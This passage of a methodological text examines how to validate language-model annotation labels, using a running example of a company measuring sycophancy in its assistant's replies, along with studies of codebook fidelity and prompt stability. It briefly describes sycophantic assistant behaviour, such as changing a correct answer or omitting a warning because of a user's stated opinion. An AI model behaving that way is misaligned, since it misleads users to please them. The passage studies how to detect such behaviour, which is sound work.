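| Another model's labels | Not if it gets the same rule | Only through that model's reading | Unlikely |

Human labels are not independent if the company gives its readers the same rule it gave the model. Careful readers will then mark the vaccine reply as sycophantic because the rule requires it. Their labels are a good check on whether the model followed the rule, but they don't test whether the rule fits the construct. To test the model's labels against the construct, the company has to explain the construct to its readers and let them judge the replies without the rule.

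The readers must also work without seeing the model's labels. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes diagnostic review bias, in which a positive result on one test leads people to search a second scan more carefully for signs of disease. In the running example, the readers disagreed with the model on 100 of 1,000 replies. If they had seen the model's labels first and accepted half of the ones they rejected, measured accuracy would have risen from 0.90 to 0.95, precision from 0.50 to 0.75 and recall from 0.60 to 0.82, even though the model's labels were the same.

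Showing people a model's suggestions while they label saves time and may be sensible for producing data, but the resulting labels can't also be used to test the model. A crowd worker who secretly pastes the replies into a chatbot is a worse problem, because the company may never find out. If the chatbot runs on the labelling model, the supposedly human labels are more output from that model.

Readers of published research often can't check whether a standard is independent of the labels. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined 284 computational linguistics conference papers in which people evaluated longer pieces of generated text. Only about half included the guidelines given to evaluators or justified the choice of what to rate. Without the guidelines, nobody outside the project can tell whether the people and the model worked from the same rule.

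### What people and models both get wrong

Even people who work alone and from the right definition may share a model's errors, since models learn from what people write. Matz, Peters and colleagues (2024) could test this in *Can Large Language Models Detect Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?* because they had a recorded outcome. They used transcripts of 964 four-minute speed dates that students went on in 2007. Afterwards, each student said which partners they wanted to exchange contact details with, and in 23% of pairs both said yes.

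A 2023 version of GPT-4 read the transcripts and rated how likely each pair was to match. Four people rated 500 of the same transcripts, and another group watched the videos. Matz and colleagues compared the ratings using the correlation coefficient r, which is 0 for unrelated quantities and 1 for a perfect linear relationship. The model's ratings correlated with the human judges' ratings at 0.21 to 0.35, depending on the question and the group. The model's ratings correlated with the actual matches at only 0.12, and the transcript readers' ratings did so at 0.13. The people who watched the videos reached 0.31, so only the people who worked from text agreed with the model more than with the actual matches.

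Part of the gap arises because the outcome is yes-or-no. When 23% of pairs match, even ideal, normally distributed ratings can't correlate with the outcome above about 0.72, while two sets of ratings can have a correlation of 1. Attraction also depends on looks and tone of voice, which a transcript leaves out. A low correlation with the outcome therefore doesn't prove that the readers and the model made the same mistakes.

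The better evidence is in the words that the model and the people relied on. Matz and colleagues counted types of words in the transcripts and correlated the counts with the ratings and with the matches. Positive words such as "good" and "love" correlated with higher ratings from the model (0.28) and from people (0.19), but hardly at all with who matched (0.05). Talk about money was one of the strongest signs that a pair would not match, and neither the model nor the people gave it weight. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, calls this a shared folk theory of attraction. Pita's own example, that both took negations such as "not" and "never" for rejection, is less convincing than positive words because the human ratings hardly varied with negations (−0.06).

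If Matz and colleagues had used only the transcript readers as their standard, they would have credited the model for responding to positive tone. The company runs the same risk, because its readers and its model might both look for gushing praise and miss an assistant that changes its answer and tells a user, in a flat tone, that 18 minus 12 is 5.

### Outcomes, constructed answers and other models

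Recorded outcomes are attractive as a standard when, as with the contact details, the model can't have influenced them. The students made their choices in 2007, long before the model existed. Outcomes lose this advantage once people act on the labels. *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (Worster and Carpenter, 2008) discusses a study of whether scans can detect a blockage in a shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The standard was whether a surgeon decided to operate, but the surgeons had certainly looked at the scans. Likewise, user complaints about flattery could help check the company's labels, but not once the company uses those labels to block replies, because users can't complain about replies they never see.

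An outcome can also be independent but only loosely tied to the construct. People exchange phone numbers out of politeness, and users complain for all sorts of reasons. (How to test labels against outcomes of this kind is a subject of its own.)

Another option is to create texts whose right answer is known in advance. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) had 34 language models rate 12 personal profiles, which were built from ten psychological and relational constructs to be socially attractive, mixed or unattractive. The intended answers did not depend on any of the ratings. Because a profile may not come across as intended, it also matters that 198 people rated six of the profiles and their ratings reproduced the three levels.

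Constructed texts tend to be too easy to label. Kohn and colleagues describe the same weakness in medical studies that compare the sickest patients with the healthiest volunteers. In the heart failure study, the blood test correctly ruled out acute heart failure in 76% of the patients who did not have it. The figure would have been about 82% if the researchers had left out 72 patients whose chronic heart trouble also raised the marker. A company that tests its labels on obvious flattery and dry factual answers will likewise learn little about cases like the vaccine reply, where its rule goes wrong.

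Arithmetic questions like those Vennemeyer and colleagues used come closer to meeting all three conditions. A program can check both whether an answer is right and whether the user's opinion changed it. But results on arithmetic may not carry over to questions about politics or a user's poetry, where no program can check the answer.

Labels from another model are the cheapest reference and the weakest. If the company gives a second model the same prompt rule, the reference depends on the rule under test. The two models are also likely to share errors. In the speed-dating study, GPT-4's ratings correlated with those of Anthropic's Claude 3 at 0.71 on average, almost as high as the agreement between separate runs of GPT-4, which was 0.74 on a related measure. Comparing GPT-4 with Claude would have made GPT-4's ratings look excellent. Only the comparison with recorded matches showed that the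 ratings were weakly related to who matched.

*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports agreement of 0.79 to 0.86 among three model judges and 0.59 to 0.70 between models and people. Shared errors among the models could explain the gap, but so could inconsistency among the people, who agreed with each other at only 0.69 to 0.72.

### When the rule is the construct

Some categories are defined entirely by a rule, so a label that applies the rule correctly is correct. If a law defines a minor as anyone under 18, it makes no sense to ask whether a 17-year-old is really a minor under that law. Similarly, a company could adopt a written policy that its assistant must never agree with an opinion the user has stated, and ask a model to mark the replies that break it. Even if the policy is a bad one, the vaccine reply would break it, and the model would be right to mark it.

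This objection is correct, but if the company accepts it, it can report only how many replies break the policy. To report how many are sycophantic, it must also show that the policy captures sycophancy. Whoever checks the labels must now use the policy, because it defines what is being measured, but the check must still be independent of the model and its labels, because the model can misread the policy. For example, OpenAI's published specification for its models says that a refusal should typically be one sentence long and never preachy. A program can count the sentences, but judging whether a refusal is preachy takes a reader who has the specification and hasn't seen the model's label.

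In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) audited models against specifications of this kind. They took 46 statements from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and 23 from Google, and had GPT-4.1 generate 20 prompts to test each statement. Sixteen models from six developers answered the prompts, and a language model judged whether each answer complied. For the main result, each developer's model judged its own answers against that developer's specification. Anthropic's model complied 81.6% of the time by its own judgment, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%.

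Ahmed and colleagues use this test as a minimum requirement, although it resembles the circular arrangement in the previous section. A model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when the developer's own model is the judge. Failing such a lenient test is informative, as Worster and Carpenter explain with the brain scans. The scans did poorly even though the surgeons had used them to decide, so their true accuracy was probably even worse. In the audit, a failure means the model broke the rule or the judge misapplied it, and a developer would want to know about either. A pass could mean the model misread the rule in the same way both times.

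Ahmed and colleagues also averaged the scores of three judges from different developers and got similar results. This suggests that the models didn't score their own answers especially leniently, but it doesn't rule out errors that all three judges share. The percentages also don't show how often the models break the rules in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts to draw out a range of compliant and non-compliant answers. The comparison between companies is even weaker, because each had its own rules and judge, and Google's rules were written in 2022 for Sparrow, an earlier chatbot.

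One of OpenAI's rules shows that "the rule is the construct" can be ambiguous. Under this rule, the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm, but also disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. Most models scored badly on it. In one example, the judges marked answers non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. Ahmed and colleagues think the judges followed the narrow wording and missed the spirit of the rule.

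If the company defines the policy by its wording, the judges had a reasonable argument, and the low scores accurately measure compliance with a badly written rule. If it defines the policy by its purpose, the scores are wrong. But then the construct is preventing harm, which the wording can fail to capture, so the company still has its original problem. It has to choose between these definitions before it can say whether any label is correct.

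### Whether every construct is its own measurement

Someone might extend the objection to all constructs and say that sycophancy is whatever the labelling procedure detects. The physicist Percy Bridgman defended a general version of this idea, known as operationalism, in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). He held that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations used to measure it. In his view, length measured with a rod and length measured with light were, strictly speaking, two concepts whose measurements happened to match where both applied.

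Operationalism usefully forces researchers to say exactly what they did, but it treats every new model or reworded prompt as defining a new concept. In the study of cognitive distortions, GPT-4 found emotional reasoning far more often than GPT-4o did, and an operationalist would have to say that the two models measured different things and that neither was mistaken. The company could then never say that an update had made its labels more accurate, even though better accuracy is presumably the reason it would pay for the update.

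Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued instead in *The Concept of Validity* (2004) that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. A thermometer is valid because heat makes its liquid expand, and it would still be valid if there were no second thermometer to compare it with. Correlations with other measures can be evidence of validity but do not constitute it. The requirement that an external standard depend on the construct rests on the same idea, and an operationalist would see no reason for it.

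The causal view is hard to satisfy here because researchers use "sycophancy" for quite different behaviours, as Ye and colleagues found. If the word doesn't refer to a single attribute, there is no attribute to cause the labels. The company avoided this problem by defining sycophancy as one behaviour, changing an answer because of an opinion. Whether the assistant does this doesn't depend on what the behaviour is called.

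Pita wants stricter evidence, showing that a model reaches its label by testing the components a theory assigns to the construct and not by relying on a surface feature that tends to accompany it. Even a thermometer would fail that requirement, since it doesn't test a theory of heat. A surface feature may be good enough if the construct reliably produces it. Positive tone was a poor measure in the speed-dating transcripts because it had so little to do with who matched.

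The causal view also shows a limit that even perfect agreement between labels would not reveal. The company's model sees only the conversation, so sycophancy can affect a label only by changing the conversation's wording. If sycophantic and genuine agreement read the same, the model will give both the same label. A better prompt can't fix that, but it might help to show the model what the assistant says when the user offers no opinion.

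## Whether the model applies the rule as written

A score against the model's own labels does not show where the rule differs from the construct, or where the rule as written differs from how the model applies it. The second difference is easier to examine, because the company can change the written rule and see what happens to the labels.

Rule fidelity is how far labels match a correct application of the rule as written. It can be low even when the labels look sensible. Under the company's rule, any agreement with the user's stated opinion is "sycophantic", but language models learn from a lot of text in which that word means flattery. The model might therefore mark gushing replies and miss plainly worded agreement, regardless of the rule.

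Two tests can expose a model that doesn't apply the rule as written. The labels should stay the same when the company rewords the rule without changing its meaning, and they should change to match when the company changes the meaning. The company needs both tests, because a model that ignored the prompt would pass the rewording test, and a model that answered at random would seem to respond to every change in meaning.

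The company can catch a failure without knowing the right labels. If two versions of a rule mean the same thing but their labels differ on a share d of the replies, average rule fidelity across the two versions is at most 1 − d/2, the same limit as for two runs that disagree. The limit also applies when the company turns a yes-or-no rule into its opposite, but d is then the share of labels that stayed the same.

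### Seven tests for a codebook

Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, developed seven tests of whether a model follows a codebook. They were concerned about words that projects define differently. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which collects data on protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue. CAMEO, a codebook for political events, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy from its protest category. A model that uses a general meaning of "protest" instead of each codebook's definition will give both projects the same labels, some of which will be wrong for one project or the other.

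Four of the tests need no labelled data. Halterman and Keith ran them on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using a codebook with 12 categories of political violence in Pakistan.

- **Permitted labels.** The researcher checks whether the model's answer contains one of the labels in the codebook.
- **Recovery of a definition.** The researcher copies a definition word for word from the codebook and asks the model which label it belongs to. The answer is already in the prompt.
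- **Codebook examples.** The researcher does the same with the examples printed in the codebook.
- **Order.** The researcher reverses or shuffles the categories, which changes nothing about their meaning, and counts how many labels change.

Three of the models did well on permitted labels, definitions and examples. The fourth, OLMo-7B, did so badly that Halterman and Keith dropped it. All four were sensitive to the order of the categories.

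The tests that the models passed were easy, since a model can match a definition to an identical copy without understanding it. A model that passes on one codebook may also fail on another. Halterman and Keith read a sample of Mistral-7B's answers for a 142-category codebook for party manifestos and found that 45% broke the instructions about labels, for instance by giving several labels or inventing one.

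The other three tests use texts that people have already labelled. Halterman and Keith ran them on Mistral-7B and Llama-8B.

- **Exclusion.** The researcher adds a note to the codebook that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and adds a sentence about elephants to the document. The model should reject the category only when both additions are present, and it has to answer correctly in all four combinations.
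- **Uninformative labels.** The researcher replaces names such as "riot" with LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on, and keeps the definitions.
- **Swapped labels.** The researcher moves the names around, so that "riot" might now stand above the definition of an assassination. The model should go by the definition.

Both models did poorly on the elephant test and labelled less accurately with uninformative or swapped category names than with the original ones. Mistral-7B also did better with the names alone than with both names and definitions. In the manifestos, it assigned a welfare category to a sentence supporting education funding, although the codebook excludes education from that category.

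A drop in accuracy with uninformative names is weak evidence by itself that a model isn't applying the rule as written. Human coders would probably also make more mistakes if they had to remember what LABEL_7 meant, and Halterman and Keith did not test human coders. Swapping the names is a more revealing test, provided that the researcher swaps them everywhere. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) repeated the swap test on news reports with four small open models, and F1 fell to between 0.06 and 0.19. But the instructions and some of the definitions still used the old names, so the prompts contradicted themselves.

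Halterman and Keith needed labelled texts for the swap because they were measuring accuracy. A researcher who only wants to catch a model that ignores definitions can have it label the same texts twice, once with the original codebook and once with the swapped one. If the model labels a text "riot" the first time, and the swapped codebook puts the definition of a riot under "assassination", the second label should be "assassination". If it's still "riot", at least one of the two labels breaks its codebook.

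### When names and definitions conflict

*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) reports an audit of how often models follow a label's definition and how often they follow its name. The audit used the same three collections as Halterman and Keith, covering US protests, violence in Pakistan and party manifestos. In each codebook, the researchers reassigned the definitions so that none kept its original name. Because people had already labelled the texts, the researchers could check whether a model gave the name now attached to the correct definition or the name originally attached to it.

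They tested Mistral-7B on 1,000 texts from each collection with ten different reassignments. They also ran several other models, including the larger Llama-3.3-70B, on 200 texts with one reassignment.

| | US protests (8 labels) | Violence in Pakistan (12 labels) | Manifestos (49 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral-7B** | | | |
| Followed the reassigned definition | 10.8% | 12.9% | 3.2% |
| Kept the original name | 55.8% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
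| Neither | 33.5% | 66.2% | 66.5% |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | | | |
| Followed the reassigned definition | 24.5% | 24.5% | 0.0% |
| Kept the original name | 57.0% | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| Neither | 18.5% | 30.5% | 50.5% |

Even a model that relied only on the definitions would not have reached 100%, because these tasks are hard. With the codebooks intact, Mistral-7B's F1 was about 0.64 on protests, 0.55 on violence and 0.42 on manifestos. Its rates of following the reassigned definitions were far below these scores. On protests, picking one of the eight labels at random would have matched the reassigned definition 12.5% of the time, slightly more often than Mistral-7B did. On the violence reports, most of its answers matched neither the new definition nor the old name, which looks more like confusion than reliance on the name.

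Further training on human-labelled examples made the models more accurate with the original codebook but hardly more likely to follow a reassigned definition. Mishra and colleagues trained two models on each of the three collections. In all six cases, training made the models keep the original name more often, by 5 to 29 percentage points. They followed the reassigned definition reliably more often in only one case, by two points.

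Labelled examples in the prompt also strongly influenced the model's labels. Mishra and colleagues reassigned some of the definitions, then tested the same examples with their old labels and with labels changed to match the new definitions. F1 under the new definitions was 0.11 to 0.40 higher with the changed labels. If the company changes its rule but leaves the old examples in the prompt, many of the model's labels may still follow the old rule.

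Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, seem to disagree. They also moved definitions between labels, and they list as a key finding that models rely heavily on the definitions they receive. Their evidence is that performance fell when definitions were attached to the wrong labels. But they scored the answers against the original labels, so the fall shows only that the swap affected the model's answers, not that the model followed the new definitions.

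Mohammadi and colleagues' results fit the November audit quite well. In one task, models decided whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Performance was measured with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for guessing. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the right definitions and 0.74 on average with misplaced ones. With three equally common labels, a model that followed the misplaced definitions perfectly would have averaged about −0.2, because most of its answers would be wrong by the original labels. So GPT-4 mostly relied on the label names. Definitions mattered more on posts about mental health, where its score fell from 0.35 to 0.17, but following the misplaced definitions perfectly would have brought it to roughly zero. In their abstract, Mohammadi and colleagues write more cautiously that models "often default to their internal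 representations".

One could call a swapped codebook a silly instruction. A person given a codebook that defined "riot" as a targeted killing would probably assume it was a mistake and keep using the ordinary meaning. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave GPT-4 plainly false definitions for the sentence task, it declined to answer, which is arguably the best response. The models in the November audit are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the audit's exact rates may not carry over to them. The company needs to know whether a model follows a definition that differs from the usual one but still makes sense.

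### Definitions that are wrong but plausible

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested this with nine models and five collections of online posts that people had labelled for toxicity or hate speech. Each collection had its own definition. Casanova and colleagues first gave the models only the category name, then added the right definition, labelled examples or both. They also tried prompts that a program had optimised. In a separate test, they gave the models definitions from other collections.

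Better prompts corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial errors, and only 20.8% of the errors in which a model had stated more than 90% confidence. They also made some correct answers wrong. The models started with an average accuracy of 80.3%, so the corrections alone would have added almost seven points. The right definition raised accuracy to only 82.0%, and none of the other improved prompts did better on average.

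Some of the remaining errors are not failures to follow the rule, because Casanova and colleagues counted an answer as wrong when it differed from the human label, and human labellers don't always follow the stated definition either. Their results with the wrong definitions are better evidence of whether the models follow the definition they are given. Narrow definitions of hate speech, which require an attack on someone's race, religion or similar trait, led the models to mark too few posts, by 7 to 12 percentage points. Broad definitions of toxicity led them to mark too many, by 9 to 13 points. The definitions therefore affected the models' labels, although no wrong definition changed more than 23.1% of the labels they had given without a definition.

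The models' average stated confidence was similar whether they were given the right definition (88.1%), a wrong one (85.0% to 90.6%) or none (87.0%). This is reasonable if confidence means certainty about the answer given the instructions, but the company can't use confidence to find out whether it has pasted in the wrong rule.

A quick check before labelling may help more. Casanova and colleagues asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then used other programs to measure how similar the explanation was to each collection's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a collection's definition tended to label that collection more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between collections. Because the correlation is only moderate, the check can help in choosing between models but isn't enough to approve one.

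In *GPT as a measurement tool*, Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) report that OpenAI's models follow instructions better. They introduce GABRIEL, a software package that uses GPT to rate texts from 0 to 100 on any quality the researcher describes. They had GPT write 3,000 environmentalist tweets, split equally among clean energy, plants and landscapes, and wildlife, and then rate how "pro environment" the tweets were. Without a definition, the wildlife tweets averaged 85.4. When the definition told the model to consider only clean energy, their average fell to 6.1, while the clean-energy tweets stayed at about 93.

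The company might want to make this kind of change in meaning, and the model handled it well. The tweets were easy cases, though, because GPT wrote each of them to fit one of the three themes. Narrowing a familiar category is also easier than giving its name to something else. Together, the studies suggest that a definition can make a model apply a category more strictly or more loosely, but is much less effective at replacing what the model already associates with the name. The company could test how much the name matters by replacing "sycophantic" with "category 1" throughout its prompt and seeing which labels change.

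### Rewording the rule

*Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) provides a measure for the opposite test. A program generates rewordings of the researcher's prompt, runs them all on the same texts, and calculates how well the labels agree between repeated runs of one prompt and between different wordings. Social scientists make the same two comparisons for human coders, to see how consistent each coder is and how well coders agree with each other.

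An unclear rule can also cause low stability. The slides *Prompt Stability Scoring* report that stability is low where the construct is unclear and high where it is clearly defined. If the company's rule doesn't specify whether partial agreement counts, different wordings of the prompt may imply different answers. Both sets of labels could then be defensible, and the company should fix the rule before attributing the instability to the model.

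Reversing the order of the definitions in a codebook avoids this problem because the wording of each definition stays the same. He and colleagues did this with a detailed codebook for political events and found that an average of 21.2% of labels changed across their four models. By the limit given earlier, rule fidelity across the two orders averaged at most 89.4%. Accuracy against human labels rose only from 61.9% to 62.5%, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed how many labels changed.

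Two published studies seem to disagree sharply about how much prompt wording matters, but they varied different things and measured the effect differently. Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that the exact prompt makes little difference. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, warn that minor design choices can shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

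The GABRIEL study is best known for testing GPT on over 1,000 yes-or-no tasks that people had already labelled, on which the best models had a median accuracy of 0.85. In a separate, much smaller test of wording, Asirvatham and colleagues had GPT rate 300 snippets from State of the Union speeches on ten qualities, such as patriotic rhetoric, using 100 versions of the prompt. Some were short and plain, one was in mock-archaic English and another read like a text message. For most qualities, the ratings had an average correlation of about 0.9 with those from the standard prompt. The lowest was 0.76, for isolationism. Rewording the definitions of the qualities had a similarly small effect, except for anger towards the other party, where the correlation was 0.64.

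Camuffo and colleagues asked models which of two business ideas was more likely to succeed, keeping the descriptions of the ideas the same throughout. The largest shift, 85 points, came from asking models to answer from the viewpoint of an environmental activist instead of the company's founder. Asking which description was better written, or adding that Elon Musk or Peter Thiel backed one of the ideas, produced shifts of 12 to 13 points. Asking about writing quality changes the question, so the answer should change, and a different viewpoint arguably changes the question too. But the endorsement adds information that should not have affected the answer if the task was to judge the idea on its merits.

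They also tried rewordings that kept the meaning. Replacing words with synonyms moved the probability of choosing one of the ideas by about 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. Turning verbs into nouns moved it by 16.5 points, and rearranging the clauses put it 8 to 28 points away from the other wordings. The last two effects are smaller than the headline figure, though still large. But all three results come from one pair of descriptions, and if the choice between those two was close, a small change in wording could have had a large effect. One pair is also too few to estimate how many labels would change in a large collection.

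The two studies would be hard to compare even if they had used the same texts. A correlation shows whether texts keep their relative positions. If a new wording added 20 points to every rating, the correlation with the old ratings would be 1, but if the company counted every reply rated above 50 as sycophantic, its reported rate could rise steeply. High correlations are therefore more reassuring for a researcher comparing how patriotic speeches are than for a company counting sycophantic replies.

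In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions in a study. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one that human labels supported. The best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, and small models for about half.

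Baumann and colleagues found that prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the variation they could explain in the risk of a wrong conclusion. Differences between tasks accounted for 21% and model accuracy for 8%. This supports Asirvatham and colleagues, because it suggests that choosing one sensible wording over another usually changes little.

Yet Baumann and colleagues also found that a dishonest researcher could almost always get a desired result by choosing among the models and a handful of rewordings. Where the human labels showed no effect, at least one combination of model and wording produced a statistically significant effect in 94.4% of cases. The two findings are compatible because the researcher needs only one favourable combination. If each combination independently gave a false result 10% of the time, trying 30 of them would give a 96% chance of at least one false result.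 Real combinations aren't independent. The 94.4% also reflects the choice of model as well as the wording, so it doesn't measure how sensitive any one model is to its prompt.

The company can therefore expect most of its labels to stay the same when it rewords the rule, especially with a strong model, but it should count how many change and check whether its sycophancy rate changes. It should also choose its wording before it sees the results.

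If many labels change when the rule's meaning hasn't, or stay the same when they should have changed, the company knows, without paying any readers, that the model isn't applying the rule as written. Passing both tests is weaker evidence, since a model can misread a rule in the same way however the company phrases it. Even if the model applies the rule perfectly, its labels may not measure sycophancy, because the rule itself may be wrong. A model that used the ordinary meaning of "sycophantic" instead of the company's rule might well label the vaccine reply better than one that followed the rule.

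## Whether the rule captures the construct

Suppose the company's model applies the rule perfectly, marking every reply that agrees with the user's stated opinion and no others. Some labels will still be wrong, including both false positives and false negatives, unless the company only wants to count replies that break the rule.

The vaccine reply is a false positive, and so is any reply that agrees with a user who is right, if the assistant would have said the same thing anyway. The rule also misses replies that withhold a correction. Suppose a user pastes in a business plan, says they are certain that sales will double every month, and asks the assistant to fix the grammar. The assistant fixes the grammar and doesn't comment on the forecast. When another user sends the same plan without voicing an opinion, the assistant fixes the grammar and warns that the forecast is unrealistic. The first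 reply is sycophantic by the company's definition, because the user's opinion made the assistant omit the warning. But the reply doesn't agree with anything, so the rule doesn't cover it.

In the earlier sample of 1,000 replies, the model raised 60 false alarms and missed 40 sycophantic replies. These counts don't show whether the rule or the model was at fault. To find out, the company can ask someone to apply the written rule strictly to the 100 disputed replies, without seeing the existing labels. If the readers were right about sycophancy, a new label that matches the model's points to a bad rule, and a new label that matches the readers' means the model misapplied the rule. The check can't find cases where the two faults cancel out, as when a model ignores the rule and correctly leaves the vaccine reply unmarked.

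### Deciding what a category means

Halterman and Keith (2026), in *What is a protest anyway?*, distinguish conceptualization, which is deciding what a category means, from scoring, which is applying that definition to a text. A conceptualization error occurs when the definition leaves out something that matters to the research question, so even an annotator who applies it perfectly will get some labels wrong. A scoring error occurs when the definition is adequate but the annotator misapplies it.

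They compare how four existing codebooks define a protest. ACE comes from a research program on extracting information from text, and ACLED is a widely used dataset on political violence and protest. The other two are CAMEO and the Crowd Counting Consortium's codebook (CCC).

| Does it count as a protest? | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protesters turn violent | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
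| One person protests alone | No | No | Yes, by implication | Yes |
| Workers go on strike | Yes | Only with a demonstration | Yes | Not recorded |
| People protest online | Probably not | No | Not stated | Yes |
| Someone goes on hunger strike | Not stated | No | Yes | Not stated |

A news report about a riot should therefore get a "yes" under three of the codebooks and a "no" under ACLED. Each label is correct under its codebook's definition, and using a better model would not show which one a researcher should use.

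Whether a rule captures the construct depends on the research question. Halterman and Keith imagine a political scientist who thinks that large, peaceful protests make it seem safer to oppose the government and wants to know whether they reduce the ruling party's vote. This researcher needs a definition that excludes riots, as ACLED's does. But ACLED also counts a gathering of three people, which is too small for this question, so even the closest of the four definitions would need changing.

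Human annotators used to force researchers to think about borderline cases by asking whether strikes count or how many people have to be present. A model asked to answer "protest: yes or no" returns a plausible label for every article instead of a question. Halterman and Keith call this failing silently. Their 2025 draft of *What is a protest anyway?* includes an example from their earlier work on communal violence in India, where they had a model judge whether police failed to intervene but did not define "intervention".

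A researcher can ask a model to list unclear cases, and several groups have proposed using models to help write codebooks. Halterman and Keith leave open whether this would make researchers too confident in the result.

They suggest two ways to judge whether a codebook is complete, and admit that neither is fully adequate. One is to check that it addresses everything experts consider relevant. The other is to give it to two experts, who should reach almost the same labels without talking to each other. The company's rule would probably pass the second test, since it's usually easy to see whether a reply agrees with an opinion. Agreement between the experts would show that the rule is clear, but both could follow it and still choose the wrong label. The first test would catch the fault only if one of the experts thought of cases where the user is right.

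### Why statistical correction doesn't help

Researchers who know that a model makes mistakes can have people label a random sample and use it to correct their results. For a simple percentage, the correction is

corrected rate = model's rate on all texts − (model's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample)

Suppose the company's model marks 12% of all replies as sycophantic. In the sample of 1,000, it marked 120 and the readers marked 100, a difference of two percentage points, so the corrected rate is 10%. The correction works because the readers were judging sycophancy. If the company had asked them to apply its rule instead, and they and the model had followed it perfectly, each would have marked 120. The correction would have been zero, and the company would have reported 12%.

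Halterman and Keith show this with a simulation of the protest study. They generated data for 10,000 simulated documents, in which peaceful protests raised the vote against the government and violent events lowered it. One document in twenty described a violent event. Simulated experts labelled 1,000 documents without error, and a simulated model labelled all 10,000 with a random error rate between 0 and 20%. Halterman and Keith then estimated the effect of peaceful protest, using the experts' labels to correct for the model's errors.

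When the definition excluded violence, the corrected estimates were right on average at every error rate, and a more accurate model only made them more precise. When it didn't mention violence, the estimates were too low even if the model made no errors. Although the experts labelled 95% of the documents correctly, they had labelled violent events as protests, and the correction treated their labels as the truth.

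The simulation can't show how often this happens in real studies, because Halterman and Keith chose the size and direction of each effect. If violent events had raised the vote by as much as peaceful ones, including them would have done no harm. A bad definition matters most when the cases it wrongly includes or leaves out differ from the others in the outcome under study.

### Right labels for the wrong reasons

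Labels can also match the construct because of a cue that may not always accompany it. Suppose the assistant's sycophantic replies usually open with praise. A model could label most of them correctly by looking for praise, but it would then miss sycophancy in a new version of the assistant that changes its answers to please users without praising them.

Pita argues that agreement with human labels can't reveal this kind of shortcut. One study he cites trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models learned to predict yes when the sentences shared most of their words. On test sentences written to make that shortcut fail, they were right less than 10% of the time, while guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

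Pita's evidence on social science constructs is less direct. It uses moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into categories such as care and authority. On one collection of texts, a model labeled authority 96% more often than human coders did. After researchers added worked examples to the prompt, the model labeled it 38% less often than the coders did. Pita concludes that an instrument whose errors reverse when the prompt changes isn't measuring the construct. But the model might have represented authority reasonably well, and the examples might have only raised the amount of evidence needed for the label. The reversal shows that the counts were unreliable, but it doesn't show what the model was responding to.

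Pita proposes a method called grain calibration, which breaks the labelling decision into parts that a researcher can inspect. He illustrates it with the care category:

1. **Split the construct into components.** According to the theory, a text expresses care if it presents a being as suffering, treats the suffering as morally relevant and takes a stance towards it.
2. **Turn each component into a yes-or-no question.** One question asks whether the text refers to suffering or vulnerability. Another asks whether someone's welfare is at stake, which separates care from mere negative feeling. A third asks whether the writer evaluates the suffering, which excludes a clinical report of an injury.
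3. **Demand evidence.** For each answer, the model must quote the words in the text that justify it.
4. **Combine the answers by a stated rule.** The researcher fits a weight to each answer so that the combination reproduces human labels as well as possible.
5. **Compare the weights with the theory.** If a question that the theory treats as essential gets almost no weight, or one question decides everything, the researcher rewrites the questions and fits the weights again.

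For a category that is either present or absent, Pita recommends logistic regression. With each answer recorded as 1 or 0, the rule for care would be

probability of care = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁·suffering + w₂·welfare + w₃·stance))

where the w's are the fitted weights. If w₁ is large and the other two are near zero, mentions of suffering decide the label almost by themselves.

The first three steps would be useful to the company. It could split sycophancy into three parts: whether the user voiced an opinion, whether the reply agreed or withheld a correction, and whether the assistant would have answered differently without the opinion. The model can quote the conversation as evidence for the first two, but for the third it would need the assistant's answer to the same question without the opinion.

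### A test of the construct or a longer rule

Splitting up the rule makes it easier to write and to repair. Pita claims that it also provides evidence about the construct, but this is much less certain, because the same model answers the smaller questions and can take shortcuts there too. For example, it might decide that a writer evaluates suffering whenever the text contains harsh words. The quotation doesn't rule this out, because the model can settle on an answer first and then find a passage that supports it. A reader who confirms that the passage supports the answer still can't tell whether the model used it to reach that answer.

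The weights have a different problem because they come from human labels. They show which answers help predict the coders' decisions. If the coders relied on a surface feature, as the people who rated the speed-dating transcripts seem to have done, the question that best captures that feature will get a large weight. Pita says the method doesn't simply maximise agreement, because the questions come from theory and the researcher compares the weights with it. But the researcher also keeps revising until the weights look right, so the procedure partly produces the final match between weights and theory.

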